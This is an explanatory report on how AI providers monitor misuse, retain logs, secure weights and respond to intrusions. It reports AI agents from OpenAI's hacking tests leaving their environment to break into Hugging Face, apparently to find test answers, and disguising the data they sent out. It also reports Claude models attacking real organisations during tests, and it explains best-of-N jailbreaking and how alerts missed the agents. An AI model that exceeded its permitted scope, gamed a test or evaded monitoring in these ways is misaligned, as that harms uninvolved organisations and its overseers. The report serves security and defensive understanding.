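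A provider can pick out attackers more accurately by counting the flags each account receives. In the same invented example, suppose the billion requests come from ten million accounts, each sending 100 a day. An innocent account gets a false flag about once every ten days. An attacker who sends 20 harmful requests in a day gets about 19 flags. If the provider reviewed only accounts with five or more flags in a day, it would review nearly every such attacker and, on average, fewer than one innocent account a day.

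In real traffic, false flags cluster in particular accounts, because people like the security engineer ask questions that set off the alarm all day. An attacker can also spread the 20 requests across 20 accounts. Each account would then have about one flag, as would more than 900,000 innocent accounts on the same day. The provider would have to connect the attacker's accounts through other evidence, such as similar text, shared payment details or matching times of use.

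Some misuse may not raise a flag on any single request. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and later, in another, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may be preparation for an attack.

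Anthropic gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. If each variation had a 0.5% chance of success, 500 attempts would give about a 92% chance that at least one worked. A system that checks each prompt alone has 500 chances to make a mistake. Reviewing the prompts together reveals hundreds of near-copies, which few legitimate customers would have a reason to send.

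Detecting stolen credentials requires an even longer record of account activity. A request made with a stolen key can be harmless in content, so the provider has to look for a change from how the owner normally uses the account. Distillation is just as hard to spot in a single request, because each answer the attacker collects can look normal.

These examples give providers a good reason to keep some information from one request to the next, but a weaker reason to keep the full text. A provider could count flags, compare volumes and store scores without keeping the prompts, and this would be enough for the flag-counting method above. But it would have to decide in advance what to score. If investigators discovered a new attack method in June, they could search prompts retained from May for earlier uses of it, whereas old scores would help only if one of them happened to detect the new method.

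### Logs as a target and a liability

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including plain-text chat histories, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. A visitor could also have taken full control of the database. DeepSeek secured it soon after Wiz reported the problem, but the researchers had found it so easily that they suspected others had too.

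The intruder in this case would not have needed to defeat the company's main defences, because the logging system had copied customers' conversations to an unprotected location. The logs also contained keys, which made the exposure worse. Software that records everything it handles will record passwords and keys unless its developers filter them out, and anyone who steals the logs can then use them to get into other systems.

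A leaked log can harm customers even if it contains no conversations. In November 2025, an attacker exported data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used to study how people used the website for its API. The data included customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. OpenAI said the breach did not expose prompts, answers, passwords, API keys or payment details. It stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers to expect phishing messages designed to trick them into giving up their credentials.

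The warning was sensible, because the data identified people who were likely to hold valuable API keys. ZDR would not have helped, since it covers prompts and answers, not records of who visited a website. The breach happened at a supplier, so even perfect security in OpenAI's own systems would not have protected its customers' data.

A court order can override a provider's deletion policy without any security failure. On 13 May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. The order applied to consumer versions of ChatGPT and to ordinary API customers, but not to ChatGPT Enterprise or to API customers with ZDR endpoints, for whom there was nothing to preserve.

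OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. The company had stored the preserved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. Later that year, the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Customers who had relied on the 30-day limit learned that its exception, "unless the law requires otherwise", could cover months of conversations, including those of people with no connection to the lawsuit.

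The promoters of OpenPCC, a technical standard for private use of AI models, argue in a piece for the Cloud Security Alliance that the only way to guarantee that nobody can steal, leak or subpoena prompts is not to store them. They have a standard to promote, but the preservation order supports their point about subpoenas. However, a provider that stored no prompts could not detect most of the patterns described above, unless the customer kept the text instead.

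### Monitoring text that the provider cannot read

OpenAI proposed something close to that on 19 August 2026 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. Its Private Safety Processing (PSP) examines related requests together without showing them to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI was then testing PSP with early customers and has since published a technical white paper.

For a customer with ZDR, the process works roughly as follows:

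1. The customer sets up storage on infrastructure that it controls, and this storage holds the prompts and answers in encrypted form.
2. OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together and look for signs of misuse.
3. If they find any, OpenAI receives a narrow signal with the category and severity of the suspected activity. It does not receive the text, even for a flagged conversation.
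4. The customer receives the full alert and investigates it with its own records. It can choose to send OpenAI some of the text if it wants to appeal or help with an investigation.

OpenAI also planned a version in which it stores the text but the customer controls the encryption keys. OpenAI's staff have no copy of the keys, so they can't open the files. Both versions still depend on OpenAI's software, because the automated system has to read the text to judge it. The customer needs some assurance that this software sends out only the short signal.

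Confidential computing could provide part of that assurance. In the 2026 conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes combining it with encryption and *remote attestation*, in which hardware produces signed evidence of the software it is running. A customer could then release its key only to a software version approved by the customer or an auditor it trusts. Tetali describes software updates as one of the unsolved problems. Providers need to change their classifiers quickly when attackers get around them, but each new version needs approval.

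OpenAI's API documentation now separates "ZDR with Private Safety Processing", which requires storage under the customer's control, from "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing". OpenAI can impose private retention on a specific customer for specific models after giving written notice. It then keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no person reviews them unless the law requires it. That exception suggests that the logs can be decrypted somehow, whether or not the customer has to take part. A business under private retention may therefore still be exposed to a court order like the one in 2025. A business that held the only copy of its content would at least receive such an order itself and be able to contest it.

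Anthropic announced a similar system about two weeks after OpenAI. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design that Anthropic developed with more than 100 businesses, including large US banks. A customer can keep the monitored data in its own account at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems check a moving window of recent traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. They send flags directly to the customer, whose staff decide what the flags mean.

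Banks and law firms had particular reasons to want this last feature. Rules on privileged legal material or unpublished financial information can restrict who may see a document, and they would usually exclude an Anthropic reviewer but already allow the customer's compliance staff. Storage, encryption keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a business can choose one without the others. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company for the storage.

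### Retention or zero retention

Anthropic's best argument for keeping the data is that it cannot link related requests after deleting them. In its August risk report, the company called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". It probably believes this, because in the same report it predicted that customers would dislike the 30-day rule and that the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Retention also protects customers from thieves who use their accounts, and it gives human investigators the full text, which they can use to clear someone the classifier has wrongly flagged.

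OpenAI accepts most of the reasoning about patterns. Its best argument is that detection requires automated access to the text over time, but doesn't require the provider to hold the text or its employees to be able to read it. A provider that doesn't hold the text has less for an intruder to steal. If its employees can't read the text either, hospitals, banks and their clients can use the best models without breaking promises about who sees their records, and they don't have to trust a rule about reviewers that the provider could later change.

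In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, describes the remaining disagreement: Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. Gogia considers OpenAI's design feasible because security teams have worked with derived signals for a generation, but thinks the hard part is verifying what happened.

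That difficulty is greatest when the customer itself is misusing the model. A dishonest company could ignore the alert or send OpenAI only its harmless records. OpenAI could still suspend the account based on the signal, but in the illustration above even two good, independent classifiers were wrong about half the time. Suspending a hospital or a bank with that error rate would be reckless. The provider would need either a much more precise system or a way to make customers hand over evidence and to check it, which is presumably why OpenAI keeps the right to impose Safety Retention in severe cases.

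Customers who can get ZDR may also be less likely to attack anyone, because providers approve them individually and a large bank, for example, has a reputation and a regulator to worry about. If harmful requests are rarer among these customers, the provider loses less by not reading the group's requests, but a higher proportion of its flags will be false alarms. Approval doesn't stop a thief from using a key stolen from the bank, and an approved company may have thousands of employees or resell access to customers the provider has never checked.

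Commercial pressure moved Anthropic further than any new evidence it has published. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the company dropped the requirement after businesses complained that they could not use its best models with sensitive information. Until the new safeguards reach them, eligible businesses can use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications. For those customers, Anthropic has temporarily given up a requirement it had called essential only weeks before. It has limited the risk by choosing who qualifies, and it can withdraw the arrangement if somebody abuses it.

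OpenAI took a comparable risk when it launched GPT-6 Astra with ZDR available to eligible API customers. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability on the company's own scale, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to begin rolling out PSP in the same month as the launch.

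OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved towards storage that the customer controls and the provider's software searches. This reduces what an attacker could take from the provider in a single theft, but it creates many smaller stores, and some customers will protect theirs less well than the provider would have. It also gives customers work that the provider used to do, such as investigating alerts. A bank already has investigators who can examine an alert about a stolen key at night, but a small software company may have nobody on duty, so the thief can keep using the key until someone reads the alert.

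## How providers record and watch their own systems

A provider also needs someone on duty for alerts about its own staff and machines. These alerts come mainly from *audit logs*, the records of who did what to the provider's systems and when. Unlike the logs of customers' prompts, they consist mostly of short entries about accounts, commands and connections. Security staff search them for signs of an active intruder. If the intruder has left, investigators use the same entries to work out what that person or program read, copied or changed.

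### What an audit log has to capture

A useful log entry shows which account made the request, what action it requested and on what target, when and from where, and whether the system allowed it. Records of refused requests are worth keeping because an intruder exploring an unfamiliar network will request many things that the stolen account isn't allowed to access.

NVIDIA requires AI clouds to log all security-relevant events, including calls to the management and control planes, authentication events such as logins, and authorisation decisions (whether to allow an account's request). A company that holds model weights also has good reason to log firmware changes and the traffic leaving its network.

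| Event | What the entry should show | What it can help to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Account, device, location, success or failure | A stolen password or key |
| Permission decision | Who asked for what, who approved it, and the result | Someone collecting access that their job doesn't need |
| Administrative command | The command, the machine and the person behind it | New accounts, disabled protections, copied files |
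| Firmware change | Old and new versions, and the route of the update | Tampering that survives a new operating system |
| Outbound traffic | Source, destination, volume and duration | Exfiltration, even if the content is encrypted |

Monitoring software on a server can't detect what someone does through the BMC, so the provider has to collect the BMC's own log as well.

Shared accounts make all these entries less useful. If 50 programs use one login, an entry shows that one of them acted but not which one. OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same login for an internal service. In July 2026, after AI agents had misused the service, the company removed the login from new workloads.

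NVIDIA sets the minimum retention period at 30 days, which is short if an intruder is patient. OpenAI traced its agents' first unexpected use of that internal service to 20 April 2026, but did not link the agents to an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, until 20 July, 91 days later. With only 30 days of logs, a company in the same position would have had no records from before 20 June. Traffic logs can be too bulky to keep for long, but records of logins and permission decisions take up little space, so a provider could keep them for a year or more.

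The European standards body ETSI added requirements in 2026, in a technical specification for AI computing platforms called TS 104 033. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, a platform should store AI-related logs securely for audits and forensic work, and protect them from alteration or deletion. It should also support a "Model Bill of Materials", a verifiable record of how a model was developed and trained. NVIDIA's rule on audit logs requires that authorised platform operators can read the logs, but doesn't address alteration. Because the logs record the operators' own actions, a provider should make sure that operators can't edit them.

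### From an event to a responder

Suppose someone uses an engineer's account to try to read a file of model weights at 3:12 in the morning. The access system allows or denies the request and logs it. Within seconds, a small program on the same machine sends a copy of the log entry to a collector on another machine. An intruder who takes over the first machine a minute later can delete the local entry but must also break into the collector to delete the copy.

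The collector receives entries from many products, puts them into a common format and converts their timestamps to one clock. If two machines' clocks differ by five minutes, the log can show a file leaving the network before anyone has opened it.

The next step is correlation, in which software looks for related log entries. The request at 3:12 means little alone, since engineers do work at night. It is more suspicious if the account also logged in from a new laptop ten minutes earlier and the server connected to an unfamiliar address soon afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company has 5,000 accounts and each of these three events happens to 1% of them on any given day. An alert for each event would produce 150 alerts a day. If the events were independent, all three would coincide by chance for one account in a million each day, or about once every 200 days across the company.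 They aren't fully independent, because an engineer who travels to a conference with a new laptop may set off all three.

The software then gives the alert a severity, which determines whether it goes to a responder immediately, even at night, or waits until working hours. The responder can call the engineer, suspend the account, stop the job or cut the server off from the network. Switching the server off is often a mistake, because this erases the evidence in its memory.

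Decoys can produce alerts that need much less interpretation. A security team plants a fake administrator password or a fake server and waits for someone to use it. No employee has a legitimate reason to use it, so a single use justifies waking a responder. In an article for the training institute SANS, Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the Hugging Face intrusion, recommends using decoys liberally against AI agents, which cannot easily tell them from real credentials and systems. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires to its research network.

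### Making a log hard to falsify

An intruder with administrator rights or a dishonest administrator can try to erase the logs of what they did. The simplest protection is to store the logs on separate machines, under accounts that the production servers' administrators don't have. One stolen account is then not enough to both commit a theft and delete the record of it.

Write-once storage further protects logs from being changed or deleted. Some optical discs physically can't be rewritten. More often, software blocks anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date, which works only as long as nobody takes over the software or resets its clock. Write-once storage also preserves mistakes, so if a program accidentally logs a password, the company can't erase it and has to change the password.

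A provider can also send the log through a *data diode*, a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. A typical design has a light source at the sending end, a detector at the receiving end and no return fibre. An intruder on the production network can still send false entries to the log store, but can't read anything in it or see whether an attack on it has worked. The receiving end can't request lost entries again, so the sender numbers the entries and may send each one more than once.

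*Hash chains* make changes to a log visible but don't prevent them. A hash function turns text of any length into a short number, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a good function even a one-letter change gives a completely different one. In a chain, the system calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash, so each hash depends on all the entries before it.

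A toy version with two-digit hashes is enough to show the effect. The log has three entries, and each has a number that stands for its text:

1. 09:00, Ana logs in (12)
2. 09:04, Ana copies the weights (45)
3. 09:10, Ana logs out (30)

The rule is to multiply the previous hash by seven, add the entry's number and keep the last two digits. The chain starts from zero.

- Entry 1: 7 × 0 + 12 = 12, so the hash is 12.
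- Entry 2: 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, so the hash is 29.
- Entry 3: 7 × 29 + 30 = 233, so the hash is 33.

Now suppose Ana wants to blame Ben, and putting Ben's name in entry 2 changes its number from 45 to 46. The table shows this and several other ways the log can end up wrong.

| What goes wrong | Hashes in the log | Can a checker tell from the log alone? | Can a checker tell from a copy of the final hash kept elsewhere? |
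|---|---|---|---|
| Ana edits entry 2 and leaves the hashes | 12, 29, 33 | Yes, because entry 2 now gives 30 | Yes |
| Ana edits entry 2 and recalculates the hashes | 12, 30, 40 | No | Yes, because the copy is 33 |
| Ana deletes entry 2 and recalculates | 12, 14 | No | Yes |
| Ana removes entry 3 | 12, 29 | No | Yes |
| The system never recorded the copying | 12, 14 | No | No, because the copy is also 14 |
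| The system recorded Ben's name from the start | 12, 30, 40 | No | No, because the copy is also 40 |

The chain therefore gives little protection unless someone keeps a recent hash where the forger can't change it. If the company had last copied out the hash at 09:01, when it was 12, Ana could rewrite everything after her login. With only two digits, about one false entry in a hundred would match by luck. Real systems use much longer hashes, commonly of 256 bits, and for the standard functions nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

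Analyzing a log cannot recover an event that never reached it. A provider can sometimes find the gap by comparing independent sources. For example, network equipment may show a large transfer from a server whose own log shows no command to send anything. The provider can also have each machine write a routine entry every minute and set an alert for when the entries stop.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

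In July 2026, Hugging Face found an intruder in its production systems and published two accounts of the incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew who was responsible. Its longer *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July. Between the two, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a set of its own models, which had left the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The models appear to have been looking for the answers to the test.

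Hugging Face uses language models to sort the signals from its security tools and try to separate real threats from daily noise. A combination of these signals revealed the intrusion, but only late. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several tools had picked up signs of the attack, but the alerts did not get a high enough priority, and nobody combined them while the attack was running.

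The agents' way of working made this harder. Lee writes that each of their early probes fell below the threshold for escalation. A person might try a few promising routes, but the agents tried thousands. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that the failed attempts hid the successful ones. On Saturday 11 July alone, the agents took 7,677 recorded actions, more than five a minute. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend cover had been inadequate.

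### Reconstructing what the agents did

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Much of this record came from the agents' own logs. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company retrieved some of these logs from an outside server the agents had been using, while it was stopping the intrusion. It then matched those entries against its own logs from its API and the servers that process datasets.

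This was partly luck, since a more careful intruder would have deleted those logs or kept them out of reach. The number is a minimum, because it covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. It also probably includes many actions that left no trace on Hugging Face's production systems for its own tools to detect. About 4,900 of the actions date from 9 and 10 July, but OpenAI dates the compromise of those systems to 11 to 13 July.

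At one minute per action, a person would need more than seven 40-hour weeks to read the whole record. Hugging Face used AI agents to build the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from false trails. It estimates that this took hours instead of days. The responders also had to decode much of the material, because the agents under investigation had disguised the data they sent. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. The rest were in the logs in unreadable form, and Hugging Face could have left them in use if it had stopped at the plain search.

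The responders first tried this analysis with leading models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked them. Noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The work involved submitting many real attack commands, and Hugging Face concluded that the safeguards could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. A classifier that receives only the text has difficulty making this distinction, because an attacker can also claim to be investigating an attack.

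Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers. This also kept the working credentials in the log away from outside companies, whose abuse monitoring logs might otherwise have stored them. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. To address the problem, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Such approval is useful if it comes before an attack, but a responder who has to apply during one loses time.

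### What the agents reached and what the companies replaced

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories, according to OpenAI. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seem connected to the test, and the only customer records they read were technical data about searches. Hugging Face used network traffic logs to rule out a bulk copy of an internal database that the agents could read, noze reports. Without those logs, the company would have known only that the agents could have copied it.

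The accounts differ slightly on whether the agents changed any code. Noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes and that its published packages matched their expected hashes. OpenAI reports that the agents modified a private repository and proposed a change, but that the branch, or working copy, was gone before anything reached production. Both may be right, because a check of a repository's current contents can miss a branch that no longer exists, while a log of the branch's creation and deletion would still show it.

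Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised servers, and replaced the affected credentials, along with many others as a precaution. According to Lee, it rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure. The agents had left pieces of test code across the systems, and responders could not distinguish these from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Rebuilding the servers from clean copies meant responders did not have to identify each suspicious file. Rebuilding alone would not have removed altered firmware, but neither company reports finding any.

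OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and began fully rebuilding the affected cluster, its database and its storage. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the hacking.

### The alerts that OpenAI received earlier

OpenAI's first disclosure credited its own security team with discovering the activity. Its later technical report gives a less flattering chronology:

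- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an internal service had failed, a second alert led responders to evidence that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.
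- On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, a third alert pointed to unusual requests involving accounts and permissions. OpenAI's investigation led it to stop the tests.

The two companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing their records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

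The monitoring tool had therefore worked two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems. The people who saw the first alert had a plausible innocent explanation, since a test of hacking ability should produce activity that looks like hacking. The quick return to testing after 5 July is harder to excuse, because by then they had evidence of a real compromise. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

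OpenAI is extending automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Under new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers. Some false alarms will now interrupt expensive experiments, which is presumably why the pause rule applies only to the most severe alerts.

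OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it is easier to show afterwards, when everyone knows what to look for. The earlier page would also have helped only if the person paged had made a better decision than the staff did on 27 June.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

A provider can rely less on alerts if it makes the weights slow to steal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a physical limit on the bandwidth out of the areas that hold the most sensitive weights, so that a thief can't remove them even if other protections fail.

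One terabyte is eight trillion bits, so sending it at one megabit (a million bits) per second takes eight million seconds, or about 93 days. The thief would have to use the whole connection for three months without being noticed. That would leave no room for legitimate traffic, so someone would probably complain about the slow connection long before the transfer finished.

The thief may be able to shrink the file by storing each weight in half a byte instead of a whole one. This cuts the time to about 46 days but usually lowers the model's quality. A thief might well accept that, since Hugging Face did its own forensic work with a compressed version of GLM-5.2.

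The limit must also apply to the combined traffic of all outgoing connections. With ten connections of one megabit per second each, an intruder could copy out the weights in just over nine days. If the limit is only a software setting, an intruder with administrator rights may be able to raise it. During the July incident, the agents used stolen credentials to open new connections between OpenAI's cloud network and the internet. Slow hardware on the only outgoing line would be much harder to change remotely.

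The method assumes that a model's useful output is much smaller than the model itself. This is easily true for a small research team. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a link of one megabit per second can carry roughly 31,000 tokens per second, far more than the team could read.

The assumption becomes doubtful when the readers are other programs. If each AI agent produces 50 tokens a second, about 600 agents fill the connection. A lab running 10,000 agents would need 16 megabits per second, enough to send out a terabyte in less than six days.

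A limit on total outgoing data does not work for a large public service. A provider that answers a billion requests a day, at 500 tokens each, sends out two terabytes of text daily. Any limit that lets the answers through would also let a terabyte of weights through in half a day. A thief who hid the weights in just 1% of that traffic would need 50 days, and nobody would notice a slower connection. The provider would then have to rely on detection again, or limit each server to roughly what it normally sends. For a server that generates 10,000 tokens a second, a limit at that level would stretch the theft to about 289 days, but a thief who controlled 100 such servers could take a different part of the weights from each and finish in about three days.

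A bandwidth limit protects keys and passwords no better than it protects research methods, because a 256-bit encryption key crosses a one-megabit-per-second connection in about a quarter of a millisecond. The agents at Hugging Face were mostly after credentials and test answers, which are also small. The limit also obstructs legitimate work when labs need to move whole models or large training updates between sites. Thiergart and colleagues would send anything above the limit on encrypted physical media, and they accept that this could make training one model across several locations infeasible.

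## Who probes provider systems for weaknesses and what they find

A slow outgoing connection helps a provider only after an intruder has got in. To find weaknesses before intruders do, providers test their own systems and pay outsiders to test them too. These testers send much the same traffic as criminals and spies, and a security team often has to respond before it knows who is sending it.

### Five kinds of probing

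| Kind | Who authorises it | Traces it leaves | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-wide scanning | Nobody | Brief connections to many addresses in turn | Closes any service that should not have answered |
| Targeted intrusion | Nobody at the provider | Unusual logins and permission requests, or very little | Cuts off access, keeps the evidence, replaces credentials |
| Contracted testing | The provider, in writing, and any other company whose systems the test covers | Much the same as a real intrusion | Responds as if it were real until a named contact confirms the test |
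| Bug-bounty research | The provider, through public rules | Requests from registered accounts, often with an identifying label | Checks the report, fixes the flaw and pays |
| Testing by AI agents | The provider, if the operator has asked | Often thousands of fast attempts, most of them failures | Finds out who runs the agents, and blocks them if they have no permission |

Scanning is so quick and easy that any machine with a public address is scanned constantly. ZMap, a program that University of Michigan researchers released in 2013, could check nearly every address on the older (IPv4) internet for one type of service in under 45 minutes from a single computer. A provider that accidentally opens a database to the internet should expect strangers to find it the same day. Some scanning companies publish searchable results, so the provider can look up its own addresses.

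In a targeted intrusion, the attacker chooses the organisation first and keeps looking until something works. In November 2025, Anthropic said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude Code tool to attack roughly 30 organisations (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Anthropic warned that groups with less experience and money could now attempt attacks on this scale (Smith, 2025). AI companies are targets as well. Hackers used Claude to break into OpenAI in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of Washington Post reporting.

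Contracted testers work from a written list of systems they may attack. A provider that rents its servers needs the host's consent to test the parts the host runs, such as the BMCs. The results also depend heavily on the organisation. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran two such exercises, which ended very differently.

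US intelligence agencies tested some of their own systems with Anthropic's Mythos model. An official told the Associated Press that the model identified flaws in highly sensitive systems within hours (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, had said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official's account is more cautious, because finding a flaw within hours does not mean that the model could exploit it in that time.

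A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. In *Security on the path to AGI*, OpenAI announced an increase in its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000. Anthropic runs its programme through HackerOne, a company that connects researchers with the owners of the systems they test. The programme's May 2026 rules tell researchers to register with a HackerOne email address and label their test traffic. These steps help responders recognise researchers, but an intruder can copy the label, so it shouldn't turn off any alarm.

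In return, Anthropic promises to acknowledge each report within three business days and not to sue researchers who follow its rules in good faith, which is known as "safe harbour". It bans phishing its staff and pays nothing for break-ins that involve an insider or physical intrusion. These limits are sensible, but they mean the bounty programme provides no evidence of how Anthropic, or a company that hosts its servers, would cope with a bribed technician or an intruder in the server room.

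AI agents can do all of this work, sometimes without anyone intending it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real organisations during the company's hacking tests. UC Today's *OpenAI, Now Anthropic* reports that the company found three such cases after reviewing 141,006 test transcripts. Hiner writes in the newsletter The Deep View that the models got in through weak passwords and exposed connection points. Two of the three organisations reportedly did not know about the attacks until Anthropic contacted them. Agents may be noisy, as they were at Hugging Face, but victims notice only if someone is checking.

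### Weaknesses that keep turning up

The simplest weakness is a data store that anyone can open, like DeepSeek's log database. In 2023, the security company Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers had published a link that was meant to share some training data but opened an entire storage account. The account held 38 terabytes, including backups of two employees' computers, passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages. The link also let visitors change or delete files. Microsoft disabled the link two days after Wiz reported the problem, but it had been public for almost three years.

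Flaws in the inference server are more worrying for the weights, because the server has to load them in readable form. In 2025, Wiz found flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server that would have let an outsider take it over without logging in. An error message revealed internal information, and the server did not adequately restrict what outsiders could do with that information. An attacker could have stolen models, read customers' data or changed the models' answers. Wiz reported the flaws in mid-May, and NVIDIA released a corrected version in early August.

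Providers often let several customers share a GPU server by putting each customer's software in a *container*, which the operating system keeps separate from the others. In 2025, Wiz found a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the GPUs. A set-up step that ran with full control of the machine used settings from the customer's container without checking them. A malicious customer could have taken over the whole server and reached other customers' data and models. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8, but every operator had to install the update. A customer who pays more to rent a whole physical server avoids this kind of flaw.

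Outsiders can use leaked credentials to get into a system without finding a software flaw. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in 2025 that an employee of Elon Musk's AI company xAI had published a working API key in a public code repository. The key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, some of which seemed to be for Musk's other companies. GitGuardian, which searches public code for secrets, alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. xAI told GitGuardian to use its bug-bounty programme, then took down the repository a few hours later. Removing a published key doesn't disable copies of it, so the owner also has to revoke the key.

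The last recurring weakness is in business software from other companies. A provider may keep its sales contacts, meeting transcripts and staff records in products that it didn't write and can't fully inspect, and these products often connect to each other. OpenAI lost customer details through Mixpanel in 2025. A year later, it emerged that a small startup's AI agents could reach a much larger set of Anthropic's records.

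### What Cathedral's agents reached at Anthropic

Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency founded the security startup Cathedral in 2026. In October, the startup told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The Washington Post made the case public on 26 October after reviewing a draft of Cathedral's report.

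The agents got in through flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies used for administration and sales. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems. These held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records. Cathedral informed the software's suppliers but has not named them publicly, for security reasons.

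Anthropic says the agents did not reach customers' messages to its models, the models' replies, the code of its AI systems or the weights. It also says Cathedral first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12 hours probably cover only the successful attack on the business software. The figure would then measure how quickly agents can get through a weak supplier, and the days of failure would be mild evidence that Anthropic's own software was harder to break.

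Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day, according to a spokesperson's statement quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). A thief would still have had whatever the agents read before the first flag. Anthropic turned off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it, and found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

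The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral's draft describes a severe gap between new methods of attack and the defences around some of America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security. Each has an incentive to take its position. Cathedral sells AI security tools, has raised $160 million and has contracts with three federal agencies. Anthropic has to reassure customers and was already in conflict with the Trump administration.

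Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the newspaper's request. According to 凤凰网, he said that the researchers had found a significant problem, and that Anthropic could have done better, although managing the risks from connected outside software is hard for everyone. An employee who resigned from Anthropic in September had also publicly criticised the company for relying on conventional business software.

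Anthropic's list of what the agents did not reach is reassuring about the model weights but less so about the company's research, which can leak through staff chats. Salary details would also help a foreign intelligence service decide which employees to approach.

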